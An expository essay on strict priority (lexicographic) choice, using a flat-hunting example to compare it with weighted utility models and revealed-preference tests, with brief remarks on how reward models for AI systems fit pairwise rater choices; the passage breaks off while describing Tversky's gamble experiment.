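# Inferring strict priorities from observed human choices

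## What does it mean to choose by strict priority?

Someone who chooses by strict priority compares the options on the most important attribute and takes the better one. The second attribute matters only if the options tie on the first, and the third only if they tie on both. Economists and psychologists call such rules lexicographic because they work like the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the first letter at which two words differ determines which comes first. The usual alternative is weighing, where enough small advantages make up for a large disadvantage. Most statistical methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices assume weighing, both in market research and in training AI systems. An analyst who sees only the choices has to infer which kind of rule produced them, and the two kinds lead to the same choice more often than one might expect.

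The running example is Nora, who is looking for a flat. Each flat is quiet or noisy, near her work or far from it, and cheap or expensive. She cares about noise, distance and price, in that order. Three digits show whether a flat is quiet, near and cheap, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 110 is quiet, near and expensive. There are eight possible kinds of flat.

### The rules

Strict priority ranks attributes from most to least important. Option x beats option y if x is better on the first attribute where they differ. Nora's ranking is therefore 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000, with every quiet flat above every noisy one. For example, she chooses flat A (100), which is quiet but far and expensive, over flat B (011), which is noisy but near and cheap.

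That rule is very sensitive to small differences. If the listings gave noise in decibels, a difference of one decibel would outrank any saving in rent. The lexicographic semiorder adds a threshold, so that a difference on an attribute counts only if it exceeds a set amount. Tversky (1969) used this rule to construct the experiments in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his example, an employer regards intelligence as far more important than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats one applicant as brighter only if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. With a threshold of 3 decibels, Nora would treat flats at 40 and 42 decibels as equally quiet and compare them on the next attribute, but she would choose a flat at 40 decibels over one at 46. Such a rule can make pairwise choices circular, which a later section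 discusses. On yes/no attributes the threshold has no effect, so the semiorder is the same as plain strict priority.

The weighted additive rule multiplies each attribute value by a weight and adds up:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The chooser takes the option with the highest sum. This rule is compensatory, because high values on other terms can make up for a low value on one. Some weights, such as 4, 2 and 1 for Nora, nevertheless produce the same choices as a priority order. Equal weighting, or tallying, sets all the weights to 1 and counts advantages.

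Take-the-best resembles strict priority but applies to a different kind of question. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a model of how people judge facts they do not know, such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one, provided recognition is a guide to size. Someone who knows both recalls the cue that best predicts population, such as having a team in the top football league. If one city has a team and the other does not, or the person does not know whether the other does, the person stops searching and picks the city with the team. Otherwise the person tries the next cue, and guesses if the cues run out.

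The order of the cues comes from their validity, which Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, define as v = R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong inferences that the cue gives when used alone. They use the rule to infer which of two American cities has the higher homelessness rate, with six cues, of which rent control is the most valid at 0.90. Los Angeles and New York have the same values on the first five cues, so the rule uses the sixth, public housing, and correctly picks Los Angeles. New York has rent control and Chicago does not, so the rule picks New York, which is wrong because Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New York 5,024.

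A take-the-best judgment can therefore be wrong in a way that Nora's preference for quiet cannot, because her order records what she cares about, while an order of validities ranks cues by how well they predict. She may well use strict priority to choose a flat and take-the-best to guess, from the street and the floor, which of two flats is quieter. Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making*, which reproduces a catalogue of rules by the psychologists Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes, puts the two under one heading and notes that "validity" has to replace "importance" in the description. That substitution turns a claim about what a person wants into a claim about what they believe.

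In elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, the order of attributes is random. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) set out the model formally in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. An aspect is a feature that an option has or lacks, and each aspect has a positive weight. At each stage, the chooser draws one of the aspects that some but not all of the remaining options have, with probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option without it. This repeats until one option is left.

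Suppose Nora's weights are 4 for quiet, 3 for near and 2 for cheap, and the menu is 110 (quiet and near but not cheap), 101 and 011. She draws quiet first with probability 4/9, which leaves 110 and 101. She then draws near before cheap with probability 3/5, which leaves 110. Over all possible orders, she chooses 110 about 49% of the time, 101 about 30% and 011 about 21%. Tversky held that the order is fixed on any one occasion but varies between occasions with the person's state of mind. Kohli and Jedidi prove that the rule is equivalent to strict priority with an order drawn at random. When the weights are very far apart, she draws the same order almost every time, so the rule approaches ordinary strict priority.

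Conjunctive screening sets a minimum on each of several attributes and removes every option that misses any of them. In the Hastie and Dawes catalogue, the chooser either takes the first option that passes or keeps all that pass for closer comparison. The rule is noncompensatory because an option that misses one minimum is removed however good it is otherwise, but the rule need not follow an order of importance. For example, Nora may care most about quiet and still never look at a flat above her budget.

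Here is how the rules treat the pair of flats A (100) and B (011).

| Rule | Assumption | Nora takes | Compensatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | quiet, then near, then cheap | A | no |
| Lexicographic semiorder | same order; a yes/no difference exceeds the threshold | A | no |
| Weighted additive | weights 4, 3, 2 | B, by 5 to 4 | yes |
| Equal weighting | all weights 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | yes |
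| Take-the-best | she is judging which flat will let sooner, and quiet predicts that best | A, as her answer | no |
| Elimination by aspects | weights 4, 3, 2 | A with probability 4/9, B with 5/9 | no |
| Conjunctive screening | must be near work | B | no |

### Values, shortcuts and appearances

Someone who reports that Nora "has lexicographic preferences" could mean at least three things.

The strongest claim is about her values. Quiet comes first for her, and no saving in rent or travel would make up for noise. She would stand by this however long she thought about it.

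A weaker claim is that Nora uses the priority rule as a shortcut. She would put up with noise for a big enough saving, but there are forty listings and working out how much noise each saving is worth is tiresome, so she sorts by quiet and looks no further. This shortcut can work well, although the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, called lexicographic ordering "naively simple". *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* examines how much a chooser in this situation, whose "true" preferences are a weighted sum, loses by using a version of elimination by aspects with a fixed order. The shortcut was highly effective over a range of conditions, but when preferences were strongly compensatory, an equal-weights rule that used the shortcut only to break ties did better.

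Similarly, for judgments of fact, Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression across 20 problems, from house prices to ozone levels, while looking up fewer than a third of the cues. *Take-the Best and Other Simple Strategies* (2006), a theoretical analysis, finds the rule effective in many environments but, when there is error, hardly better than a naive model that relies on one option being at least as good as the other on every cue.

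An experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, shows that feedback can change how often people's choices fit a rule. Participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Choices fit take-the-best more often over time in the group whose feedback mostly followed that rule, and less often in the group whose feedback mostly followed a weighted sum. This is what we would expect if people were using take-the-best as a shortcut. But the task had right answers, so the experiment isn't evidence about how people choose when the question is what they want.

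The weakest claim is that Nora chooses as if she followed a priority rule, though she may in fact weigh every attribute. If she uses positive weights that put quiet above near and near above cheap, her choices can differ from strict priority on only one of the 28 pairs that the eight flats can form, A against B. In 19 pairs, one flat is at least as good on every attribute, so both rules must choose it. The rules also agree on eight of the other nine. If Nora never had to choose between A and B, her record fits both accounts perfectly.

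Good fit to past choices is weak evidence for the same reason. Birnbaum (2010) tested the priority heuristic, a variant of the lexicographic semiorder for choices between gambles, with extra features chosen to reproduce earlier data. In one test, two changes that were each too small to decide the choice alone could together reverse most people's preferences, which means that those people were combining attributes. This result concerns gambles and may not carry over to flats. Jedidi and Kohli (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, studied preferences among personal computers and concluded that two-thirds of their subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard kind. The count therefore depends heavily on how many variants the analyst admits, and even the one in five might have given up their favourite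 attribute for a large enough discount.

Saying that somebody chooses by strict priority is informative only if the attributes are fixed beforehand. The economist Mandler points out that any preference can be represented as a lexicographic ordering based on some well-ordered set of yes/no criteria. For Nora's choice among the eight flats, the first criterion could be "is it her favourite?", the second "is it one of her top two?", and so on. She would then count as choosing lexicographically even if she weighs every attribute.

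These distinctions matter when someone else acts for Nora, whether a letting agent, a sister or software. Suppose a noisy flat comes up next to her office at half the usual rent. If her values are strictly ordered, the agent should ignore it as long as any quiet flat is available. If she sorts by quiet only to save time, the agent should ring her at once, because an agent with more time than Nora should do the weighing she skipped. If she has been weighing all along, what the agent should do depends on weights that her past choices may not determine.

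An agent who mistakes a shortcut for a value will keep good flats from her, and she may never find out. If the agent instead treats a value as a heavy weight, sooner or later a discount will seem large enough to outweigh it, and the agent will sign for a flat she would have refused at any price. This probably becomes more likely as the agent searches more flats, since a wider search turns up more extreme bargains.

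### From choices to scores

People are not perfectly consistent. As Tversky noted, someone who faces the same two options repeatedly will often take one on some occasions and the other on the rest. Statistical models therefore predict probabilities. In the logit model each option i in a menu has a utility u(i), and the chance of choosing it is exp(u(i)) divided by the sum of exp(u(j)) over every option j in the menu. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a score s:

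P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The chance of choosing an option is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by 1, 88% when it leads by 2 and 98% when it leads by 4. If Nora's scores are weighted sums with weights 4, 3 and 2, flat B leads by 1 and she takes A about 27% of the time. Doubling all the weights increases B's lead to 2 and lowers A's chance to about 12%, so the size of the weights reflects how consistently she chooses as well as what she wants.

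Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects also has a logit form, but the logit describes the choice of the next aspect instead of the choice of an option. They illustrate the difference with the economist Gérard Debreu's example of a buyer choosing among two nearly identical recordings of a Beethoven symphony and one Debussy record. If the buyer likes all three equally, the logit model gives each a probability of one third. Elimination by aspects, with equal weights on Beethoven and Debussy, gives the Debussy record a probability close to one half and splits the rest between the two Beethoven recordings.

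A reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the outputs of an AI system. Human raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers fit a function, usually a neural network, that gives every answer a single score, adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices. That one score has to represent whatever priorities the raters followed. The developers then train the system further to produce answers with high scores.

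No numerical utility function can represent a strict priority order over two continuous attributes. This result is due to Debreu, and Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof. Each value of the first attribute would need its own interval of the number line, and each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more real values than rational numbers. A strict priority order over finitely many options, such as Nora's eight flats, always has a utility function.

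## What does a weighted-utility model learn from someone who never trades off?

Suppose a market researcher fits a logit model to Nora's choices between pairs of flats, with each flat's utility a weighted sum of quiet, near and cheap. Nora follows her priority order, so there are no true weights to find. The software will still report weights, and they will often predict her choices well, but it is much harder to say what they mean.

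### Weights that imitate a priority order

With yes/no attributes, a weighted sum can reproduce a priority order exactly. If quiet is worth 4 points, near 2 and cheap 1, each flat's score is its three-digit code read as a binary number, so 111 scores 7, 110 scores 6, and so on down to 0 for 000. This matches Nora's ranking because each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it, so nothing lower down can make up for a loss higher up. Martignon and Hoffrage proved in *Fast, frugal and fit* (2002) that any weights with this property put options with yes/no attributes in lexicographic order. The weights 4, 3 and 2 lack this property because 4 is less than 3 + 2, so they favour flat B (011) over flat A (100).

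Many other sets of weights give the same ranking. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 make being near seem worth ten times as much as being cheap, while weights of 4, 2 and 1.9 make it seem worth hardly any more. Nora's choices give no reason to prefer either set, because both match her choice in every pair. Jedidi and Kohli therefore warn against reading such weights as part-worths, the market researcher's term for how much utility each feature contributes.

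The range of weights required also grows quickly as attributes are added. If each weight is double the next, the largest of 16 features' weights is 32,768 times the smallest. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, point out that such a ratio severely strains any regression-like method. They also call an additive model compensatory only if its weights are constrained so that lower features can make up for a higher one. This terminology seems right to me, since an unconstrained weighted sum can fit perfectly whether or not the chooser weighs one feature against another.

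### When the record contains no errors

A logit model must give the probability of each choice as well as rank the options. Researchers usually fit one by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Two different flats can be compared in 13 ways, because on each attribute Nora's preferred flat may be better, equal or worse. Suppose her record contains one pair of each kind and she always chose the flat she prefers. With weights 4, 2 and 1, the model gives this record a probability of 25%. Doubling the weights once raises this to 65%, twice to 95% and three times to 99.9%. Scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so no set of weights is best and the maximum-likelihood estimates grow without limit. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable.

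In practice something stops the weights from growing. The software may reach its step limit, or the analyst may have added a penalty on large weights, which amounts to a prior belief that the weights are probably small. If that prior is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation 1, the 13 choices give weights of about 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model predicts that Nora takes A over B 70% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, the weights are about 3.8, 1.7 and 0.6, and the prediction is 83%. Nora in fact takes A every time, and the difference between the two predictions comes entirely from the analyst's prior.

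Widening the prior further brings the ratios of the weights towards 4:2:1. This follows from the penalty and is not a discovery about Nora, because 4, 2 and 1 are the smallest weights that give her preferred flat a lead of at least 1 in every pair.

LINMAP, a fitting method that uses only the order of preference, goes wrong differently. Jedidi and Kohli applied it to simulated choosers who followed priority orders with some error. In most cases it gave a weight of zero to all attributes but one, and it never gave more than two a positive weight. An analyst who took these weights literally would conclude that the chooser did not care about the other attributes.

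### When Nora errs one time in ten

Occasional errors keep the estimates finite. Suppose Nora picks the wrong flat 10% of the time for every kind of pair, perhaps because she sometimes clicks on the wrong listing. If the 13 kinds of pair are equally common in a long record, maximum likelihood gives weights of 2.50 for quiet, 1.05 for near and 0.35 for cheap.

These weights still have the dominating property, so in all 13 kinds of pair the model gives the higher probability to the flat Nora's order favours. Nora chooses that flat 90% of the time, and no model could match her choices more often. The model does less well on the probabilities themselves. The table gives the predicted chance that Nora takes the flat her order favours, first for a record in which the 13 kinds of pair are equally common, then for one in which the 28 possible pairs of flats are equally common.

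| The flat her order favours is | True chance | Predicted, 13 kinds equally common | Predicted, 28 pairs equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| better on all three attributes | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| quieter, otherwise equal | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| quieter, but neither near nor cheap when the other is both | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| nearer, otherwise equal | 90% | 74% | 80% |
| nearer, but not cheap when the other is | 90% | 67% | 67% |
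| cheaper, otherwise equal | 90% | 59% | 67% |

The logit model cannot do better because it ties the chance of an error to the size of the lead. A 90% chance of a correct choice requires a lead of 2.2. Cheap would need a weight of 2.2, near would need 4.4 to beat cheap by that much, and quiet would need 8.8 to beat the two together by the same margin. But a flat that was better on all three would then lead by 15.4, and the model would predict an error about once in five million choices, while Nora makes that error once in ten. Fitting the model to her choices shrinks the weights as a compromise, so it overestimates her accuracy on lopsided pairs and underestimates it on close ones.

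When a choice comes down to price, Nora acts on it as reliably as she acts on noise. An analyst who saw the 59% might wrongly conclude that she hardly notices price.

The last column of the table comes from weights of 2.65, 1.41 and 0.72. Only the mix of pairs Nora was shown has changed, yet quiet now appears to be worth 3.7 times as much as cheap, down from 7.1 times. This matters because taste and consistency both affect the size of logit weights, and analysts usually use ratios to separate them. *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices* (Louviere and Meyer, 2012) gives an example with two buyers who both value quality at 1.5 and price at 0.5. The less consistent buyer gets estimated weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and the more consistent one gets weights about three times as large. Someone comparing the estimates rather than their ratios would think the buyers had different tastes.

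Louviere and Meyer report the same problem in two experiments, on flights and pizzas, where differences in consistency accounted for 22% of the variation between people in the weight on airfare and 21% in the weight on pizza prices. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is enough to mislead. Dividing one weight by another removes the effect for buyers who make trade-offs, so both buyers in the example come out at 3 to 1. It doesn't help with Nora, who has no underlying ratio to recover.

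All this assumes that Nora's error rate is the same for every pair of flats. If she made fewer errors when one flat was better on every attribute, the logit's probabilities would be closer to the true ones.

### Beyond the range of the data

With graded attributes, such as decibels and rent, imitation depends on how much the attributes vary. Jedidi and Kohli prove that a weighted sum reproduces a priority order over attributes with finitely many grades if and only if, for every attribute k,

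wₖ × (smallest step on attribute k) > the sum, over all less important attributes j, of wⱼ × (full range of attribute j).

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order only if the smallest possible gain on one attribute outweighs the largest possible loss on all lower-priority attributes combined. Clock time meets this condition. We compare times by hours, then minutes, then seconds, and we get the same order by converting everything to seconds, with weights of 3,600, 60 and 1. This works only because minutes and seconds stop at 59. If a clock could show 1:75, the conversion would put it later than 2:05, even though its hour is earlier.

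The weights have to be further apart when the grades are unevenly spaced. In one of Jedidi and Kohli's examples, three attributes each have grades worth 0, 10 and 99, so the smallest step is 10 and the range is 99. If the third attribute has a weight of 1, the second needs a weight above 9.9. If the second is then given a weight of 10, the first needs a weight above 108.9.

Suppose that last year's listings for Nora either matched on noise or differed by at least 5 decibels, and that rents differed by at most £200 a month. She always took the quieter flat. A weighted sum fits her record if 5 decibels count for more than £200, so a decibel must be worth more than £40. The record sets no upper limit, so £41 and £4,000 both fit, and the figure the analyst gets depends on the penalty and the units of measurement.

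Suppose the software settles on £60 per decibel. This year a flat comes up that is 5 decibels louder and £400 cheaper. At that rate the extra quiet is worth £300, so the model predicts that Nora will take the louder flat. She takes the quieter one, as she always has. The model would also fail if rents stayed within the old range but the noise differences got smaller, because it would predict that she would accept 1 extra decibel to save £100. If Nora had slipped a few times last year, the software would have reported a more definite figure, but her slips would have determined it.

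*A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that strict priority is unreasonable mainly when differences on the important attribute are marginal, and that its rigidity does no harm to people who never face such comparisons, such as many buyers choosing between two phones. But the larger the differences on the top attribute, the lower the minimum weight needed to explain the choices. Choices in the markets where a priority order does the least harm are therefore also the least informative about how people would respond to a marginal difference. The same lack of data on marginal differences makes strict priorities hard to tell from steep trade-offs in surveys, which a later section discusses.

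### Tests on invented and real choosers

Louviere and Meyer invented 15 pizza buyers to see what an analyst would conclude about people who don't trade off attributes. Each buyer had a fixed rule, such as accepting a pizza only if the price was low and the crust thin, and applied it to all 16 combinations of two brands, two prices, two crusts and two numbers of toppings. These are screening rules, not priority orders, but both are noncompensatory.

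A single logit model with four weights seemed to fit the 240 answers well. The weights had sensible signs, three of the four were clearly or nearly significant, and the predicted share of buyers accepting each pizza matched the actual share with an r-squared of 0.73. The paper suggests that many analysts would have ended their analysis there.

The errors, however, were still systematically related to the pizzas' attributes. A rule that requires both a low price and a thin crust makes the value of each depend on the other, and a plain weighted sum has no term for that. Adding a term for every pair of attributes improved the fit but did not remove the pattern. Louviere and Meyer expect that colleagues would then advise them to allow for differences in taste, but these buyers differed in their rules. Although the fit for the group was good, the fits for some buyers were very poor. For single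 buyers, a plain weighted sum explained between 8% and 67% of the variation in answers, and the version with pair terms explained between 67% and 100%.

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, studied real people choosing apartments from menus of different sizes. They fitted logit models and analysed what people said as they thought aloud. As they expected, people processed the information differently as menus changed in size, and the logit weights shifted as a result. They found no support for their prediction that the model would be less accurate when it misdescribed the process. The weights therefore changed with menu size, but accuracy did not reveal the problem, much as Nora's weights changed with the mix of pairs while the model still predicted her favourites correctly.

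Statistical tests may not reveal that a model is of the wrong type. In *On the Recoverability of Choice Behaviors with Random Coefficients Choice Models*, Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2008) simulated markets under 128 conditions. In some markets households had different tastes, in some their past purchases affected their next one, and in some they used shortcuts to narrow the menu before choosing. They fitted logit models whose weights could vary between households, then checked whether standard criteria for comparing models identified the right type of market. The best single criterion did so in at most 34% of conditions.

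The researchers used the simulation results to develop a procedure that raised this to 81%. Since they built and scored it on the same simulations, it may do worse on real markets. Adding more households or more purchases per household did not improve its success, which suggests that a larger sample of the same kind of data would not solve the problem.

### Why weighted sums predict well anyway

Weighted sums have a good defence as tools for prediction. Louviere and Meyer, although critical of how people interpret them, accept that adding terms for combinations of attributes usually improves predictions very little. They also accept that a plain weighted sum will mimic many noncompensatory rules if more of each attribute is always better, or always worse, and if the attributes are not as negatively correlated as they can be. When the correlation is that negative, every option in the menu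 is better than each rival on at least one attribute. Louviere and Meyer trace this long-standing result to Dawes and Corrigan (1974) and to later work by Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz (1979) and by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose.

Nora's flats show why, since all sensible rules agree on 19 of the 28 pairs. In the other nine, each flat has some advantage. Someone who knew only that quiet, near and cheap were all good, and guessed in those nine pairs, would expect to predict 84% of her error-free choices. Counting advantages and guessing at ties would get 86%. Neither method uses any information about her priorities. On the nine pairs alone, guessing gets 50% and counting gets 56%.

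Noise also favors the weighted sum. *Take-the Best and Other Simple Strategies* notes that linear approximations compare better with more complicated models when the data contain error, because less is left for the complicated model to explain. A researcher with a small, noisy sample may therefore predict better with a weighted sum, even when they know that nobody in the sample computes one.

The exception for negatively correlated attributes could matter a good deal in real markets. The landlord of a noisy, remote and expensive flat will probably cut the rent until the flat offers something its rivals do not. The more often this happens, the fewer easy pairs remain. But *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicts that people make more trade-offs, and use more of the information, when attributes are more negatively correlated. If so, people take fewer shortcuts in the menus where a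 weighted sum would have trouble imitating those shortcuts. This would not help with someone whose priorities reflect her values, since she has no reason to drop them when the choice gets harder.

A weighted sum is probably enough for a landlord who wants to know which of two ordinary listings Nora will prefer, because the new listings resemble the old ones and the landlord needs only the favourite. The researcher can check the model on choices left out of the fitting. If it predicts those well, there is little reason to care how Nora made them.

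A city deciding how much to spend on quieter road surfaces might divide the weight on noise by the weight on rent and treat the result as what residents would pay for each decibel. For Nora, that figure would be an artifact of the listings she happened to see. A letting agent who finds bigger discounts than any in Nora's record has a similar problem. Developers who train an AI system to produce answers with high reward-model scores are also searching beyond the recorded comparisons. Later sections consider what happens to priorities in that search and whether two ranked reward functions would preserve them better than one.

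Even if the formula fits Nora's choices well, the researcher still can't infer how she makes them. Kohli and Jedidi show that the standard logit model is a special case of elimination by aspects. If no two options share an aspect, the first aspect drawn leaves only one option, so each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to the total weight of its aspects. These are exactly the logit probabilities, even though the chooser made no trade-offs.

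## Which patterns of choice can a priority procedure produce, and which would refute it?

An economist can ask which sets of choices a procedure could generate, instead of fitting a model to Nora's choices. If a person's choices are not among those sets, they refute the procedure, whatever the person's tastes.

The oldest test of this kind concerns ordinary preferences. When Nora takes flat x from a menu that also contains y, economists say that she has revealed a preference for x over y. Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, requires her never to reveal the opposite. Writing c(S) for the option she takes from menu S:

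WARP: if x = c(S), y is in S and x is in T, then y ≠ c(T).

If we could see Nora's choice from every possible menu, she would satisfy WARP exactly when a single ranking explained all her choices.

Nora's strict priority rule always satisfies WARP, because it ranks the flats from 111 down to 000. So does choice by checklist, a model that Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti published in 2012. The chooser goes down an ordered list of properties and at each one drops the options that lack it, unless all the remaining options lack it. This is equivalent to giving each option a binary code and choosing the highest, and 20 properties are enough to separate over a million options. But a weighted sum also ranks the options, so we cannot use WARP to distinguish Nora's rule from weighing, however many menus we see. Priority procedures can violate WARP when one of their criteria compares some pairs of options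 but not others.

### Shortlisting

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study a procedure of this kind, which they call the rational shortlist method. A screening criterion removes every option that another option on the menu beats, and a final criterion picks one of the survivors. In symbols,

c(S) = max(max(S; P₁); P₂),

where max(S; P) means the options in S that no other option in S beats on criterion P. The two criteria and their order stay the same for every menu. Neither criterion has to compare every pair.

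Suppose Nora is choosing between three flats, x, y and z. Flats x and y are in the same street, and x is cheaper. Flat y is the quietest, z comes next and x is the noisiest. Nora compares rents only within a street, so she first drops any flat if a cheaper one in the same street is available. She then takes the quietest flat left.

- From x and y she takes x, because it is cheaper.
- From y and z she takes y, because it is quieter.
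- From x and z she takes z, because it is quieter.
- From all three she takes z, because x removes y and z is quieter than x.

Her pairwise choices form a cycle. She also breaks WARP, since she chooses y over z when only those two are available, but z when x is also available. These choices don't involve any confusion. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, an arbitrator can produce the same pattern by first rejecting any allocation that another improves on for everybody, then picking the fairest of the rest.

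Two conditions describe exactly the records that shortlisting can produce, given one choice from every menu.

Expansion: if x = c(S) and x = c(T), then x = c(S ∪ T).

Weak WARP: if x = c({x, y}) = c(T) and {x, y} ⊂ S ⊂ T, then y ≠ c(S).

Under Expansion, an option Nora takes from each of two menus is also the one she takes from the two combined. Manzini and Mariotti illustrate Weak WARP with a restaurant example. If a diner chooses steak when the only options are steak and fish, and still chooses steak when the menu also has a long list of pizzas, Weak WARP rules out choosing fish when the menu has only some of those pizzas.

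A shortlister must satisfy both conditions. If Nora takes x from S and from T, nothing in either menu screens x out, so x survives the screening in the combined menu. Any other flat that survives there would also have survived in the smaller menu it came from, where it did not beat x, so x wins again. For Weak WARP, suppose she takes x over y and also takes x from a large menu T that contains both. If x screens y out, y can never win while x is available. If x beats y only on the final criterion, x still survives in any smaller menu drawn from T, because nothing in T screens it out, and it beats y again.

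For the converse, Manzini and Mariotti build the two criteria from Nora's choices. The first criterion screens out y when x is available if she never takes y from a menu containing x. The final criterion copies her choices from pairs. Suppose she takes x from a menu S that also contains z, but takes z when offered only x and z. If the screening did not remove z, then for every other flat in S there would be a menu containing that flat from which she takes z. By Expansion, she would take z from all those menus combined, which include everything in S. Since she also takes z over x as a pair, Weak WARP would forbid her to take x from S, contradicting her choice. The screening therefore removes every flat in S that could beat x in the final comparison.

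These criteria need not be the ones Nora uses. Because she never takes x when z is available, the construction uses z to screen out x. In fact, she rejects x at the end because of its noise. Both versions give the same four choices.

Horan (2016), in *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice*, removes this ambiguity by requiring both criteria to be transitive. If z screened out x and x screened out y, then z would have to screen out y, but Nora takes y over z. So z must beat x on the final criterion. Horan tests for two kinds of reversal. In a direct reversal, adding x to a menu stops Nora from taking y even though she does not take x, which shows that x screens out y. In a weak reversal, she takes x over y, yet removing y from a menu that contains x changes her choice. This shows that x does not screen out y, because if it did, transitivity would require x to screen out everything that y does.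 So no pair can show both reversals. Horan's full condition also covers some indirect reversals, in which another option hides a direct reversal.

### What no sequence of criteria can produce

Suppose Nora takes flat A over B and over D in pairs, but takes B when all three are available. Shortlisting cannot produce this pattern, however many criteria it uses. For each rival of A, the first criterion that compares the two must favour A, since A wins the pair. That criterion removes the rival, if it is still there, before any later one could remove A in its favour. So A is never removed, and every rival is.

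Manzini and Mariotti prove that every violation of WARP involves either a cycle of pairwise choices or an option that is chosen over each alternative in pairs but not from the full menu. A fixed sequence of criteria can produce only the cycle.

This makes the attraction effect a useful test. Horan describes it as a well-documented bias in which an unchosen option draws people towards another. If D is a worse version of B, adding D may move Nora from A to B. A priority procedure can account for this only if she would choose D over A when offered only those two. If she would choose A, her choices refute every procedure of this type.

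The conditions are demanding even with few options. Four options form 11 menus of two or more. *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) counts 864 ways of choosing from every menu, treating patterns that differ only in the options' names as the same. Only one follows a single ranking. Shortlisting can produce 11, and longer sequences of criteria can produce 15. Weak WARP alone would allow 304.

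### Thresholds and circles

The lexicographic semiorder produces the same cycle in an example that doesn't involve streets. Suppose flats are rated from one to three stars for quiet and for nearness, and the three on offer are rated (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3). Nora compares quiet first but ignores differences of less than 1.5 stars.

- (3,1) and (2,2) differ by 1 on quiet, which does not count, so she takes (2,2) for nearness.
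- (2,2) and (1,3) also differ by 1, so she takes (1,3) for nearness.
- (3,1) and (1,3) differ by 2, so she takes (3,1) for quiet.

Tversky's rule covers only pairs. Manzini and Mariotti (2011), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extend it to larger menus by taking each attribute in turn and removing every option that another beats by more than the threshold. When all three flats are available, (3,1) eliminates (1,3) on quiet, then (2,2) eliminates (3,1) on nearness, so (2,2) is chosen. If (3,1) is x, (1,3) is y and (2,2) is z, this choice and the three pairwise choices are the same four choices as before.

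No single score for each flat can reproduce the circle, because the score of (3,1) would have to be higher than itself. So a circle in error-free choices refutes the weighted sum and any reward model, but it does not prove that Nora uses priorities. Suppose she cubes the difference in quiet, doubles the difference in nearness and takes the flat with the larger advantage. A difference of 1 star on each gives 1 against 2, so she takes the nearer flat. A difference of 2 gives 8 against 4, so she takes the quieter one. Her choices form the same circle, yet she uses all the information, and a large enough gain on either attribute can make up for a loss on the other. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, adding transformed differences this way rules out circles only if every transformation is linear. Probabilistic versions of ranked rewards, which a later section discusses, can also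 produce circles.

### Why pairs are not enough

Manzini and Mariotti's semiorder paper shows that if the options can be listed one after another, as any finite set can, then for every possible record of choices from pairs, some lexicographic semiorder fits it. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore cannot refute the hypothesis that a person chooses by a lexicographic semiorder.

The construction gives each option its own criterion, on which that option is good, the options it beats are bad and all others are neutral. Only the difference between good and bad exceeds the threshold. When Nora compares flats x and y, the other flats' criteria cannot decide, because neither x nor y is good on them. The chosen flat's own criterion decides in its favour. Shortlisting fits any such record even more easily, with a screening step that removes nothing and a final criterion that ranks each pair as she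 chose.

An analyst who is free to invent the criteria can therefore "explain" pairwise choices that Nora made by tossing a coin. Raters for reward models usually compare pairs, so their choices alone cannot refute either procedure. To make the claim testable, the analyst has to observe choices from larger menus or fix the attributes beforehand.

Testing choices from larger menus can take a lot of computation. Twenty options form over a million menus, and Horan notes that a test may have to check all of them to find the relevant reversals. Searching for a forbidden combination then takes comparatively few steps, and their number grows with the square of the number of options. For three criteria, Manzini and Mariotti suggest trying out candidates for the first one. With two possibilities for each pair, ten options give about 35 trillion candidates, although a faster method may exist.

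The analyst does not always need every menu. Manzini and Mariotti combine their two conditions into one for records that have all the pairs but only some larger menus. If Nora takes x over y, and takes x from each of several menus, she must not take y from any menu that contains x and is made up of options from those menus. *Sequential rationalization of multivalued choice* (García-Sanz and Alcantud, 2015) shows that when ties allow a chooser to accept several options from a menu, Expansion and Weak WARP are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

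All these conditions also assume that people never make mistakes. If Nora clicks on the wrong flat once, her choices may violate Expansion even though her procedure hasn't changed. Experimenters who want to test for circles therefore ask the same questions many times, and they need a theory of why the answers vary.

### Do people choose in circles?

Tversky offered Harvard students five gambles, from a, with a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, to e, with an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. The cards showed the chance only as a sector of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky expected some students to choose between neighbouring gambles by prize and between distant ones by chance of winning.

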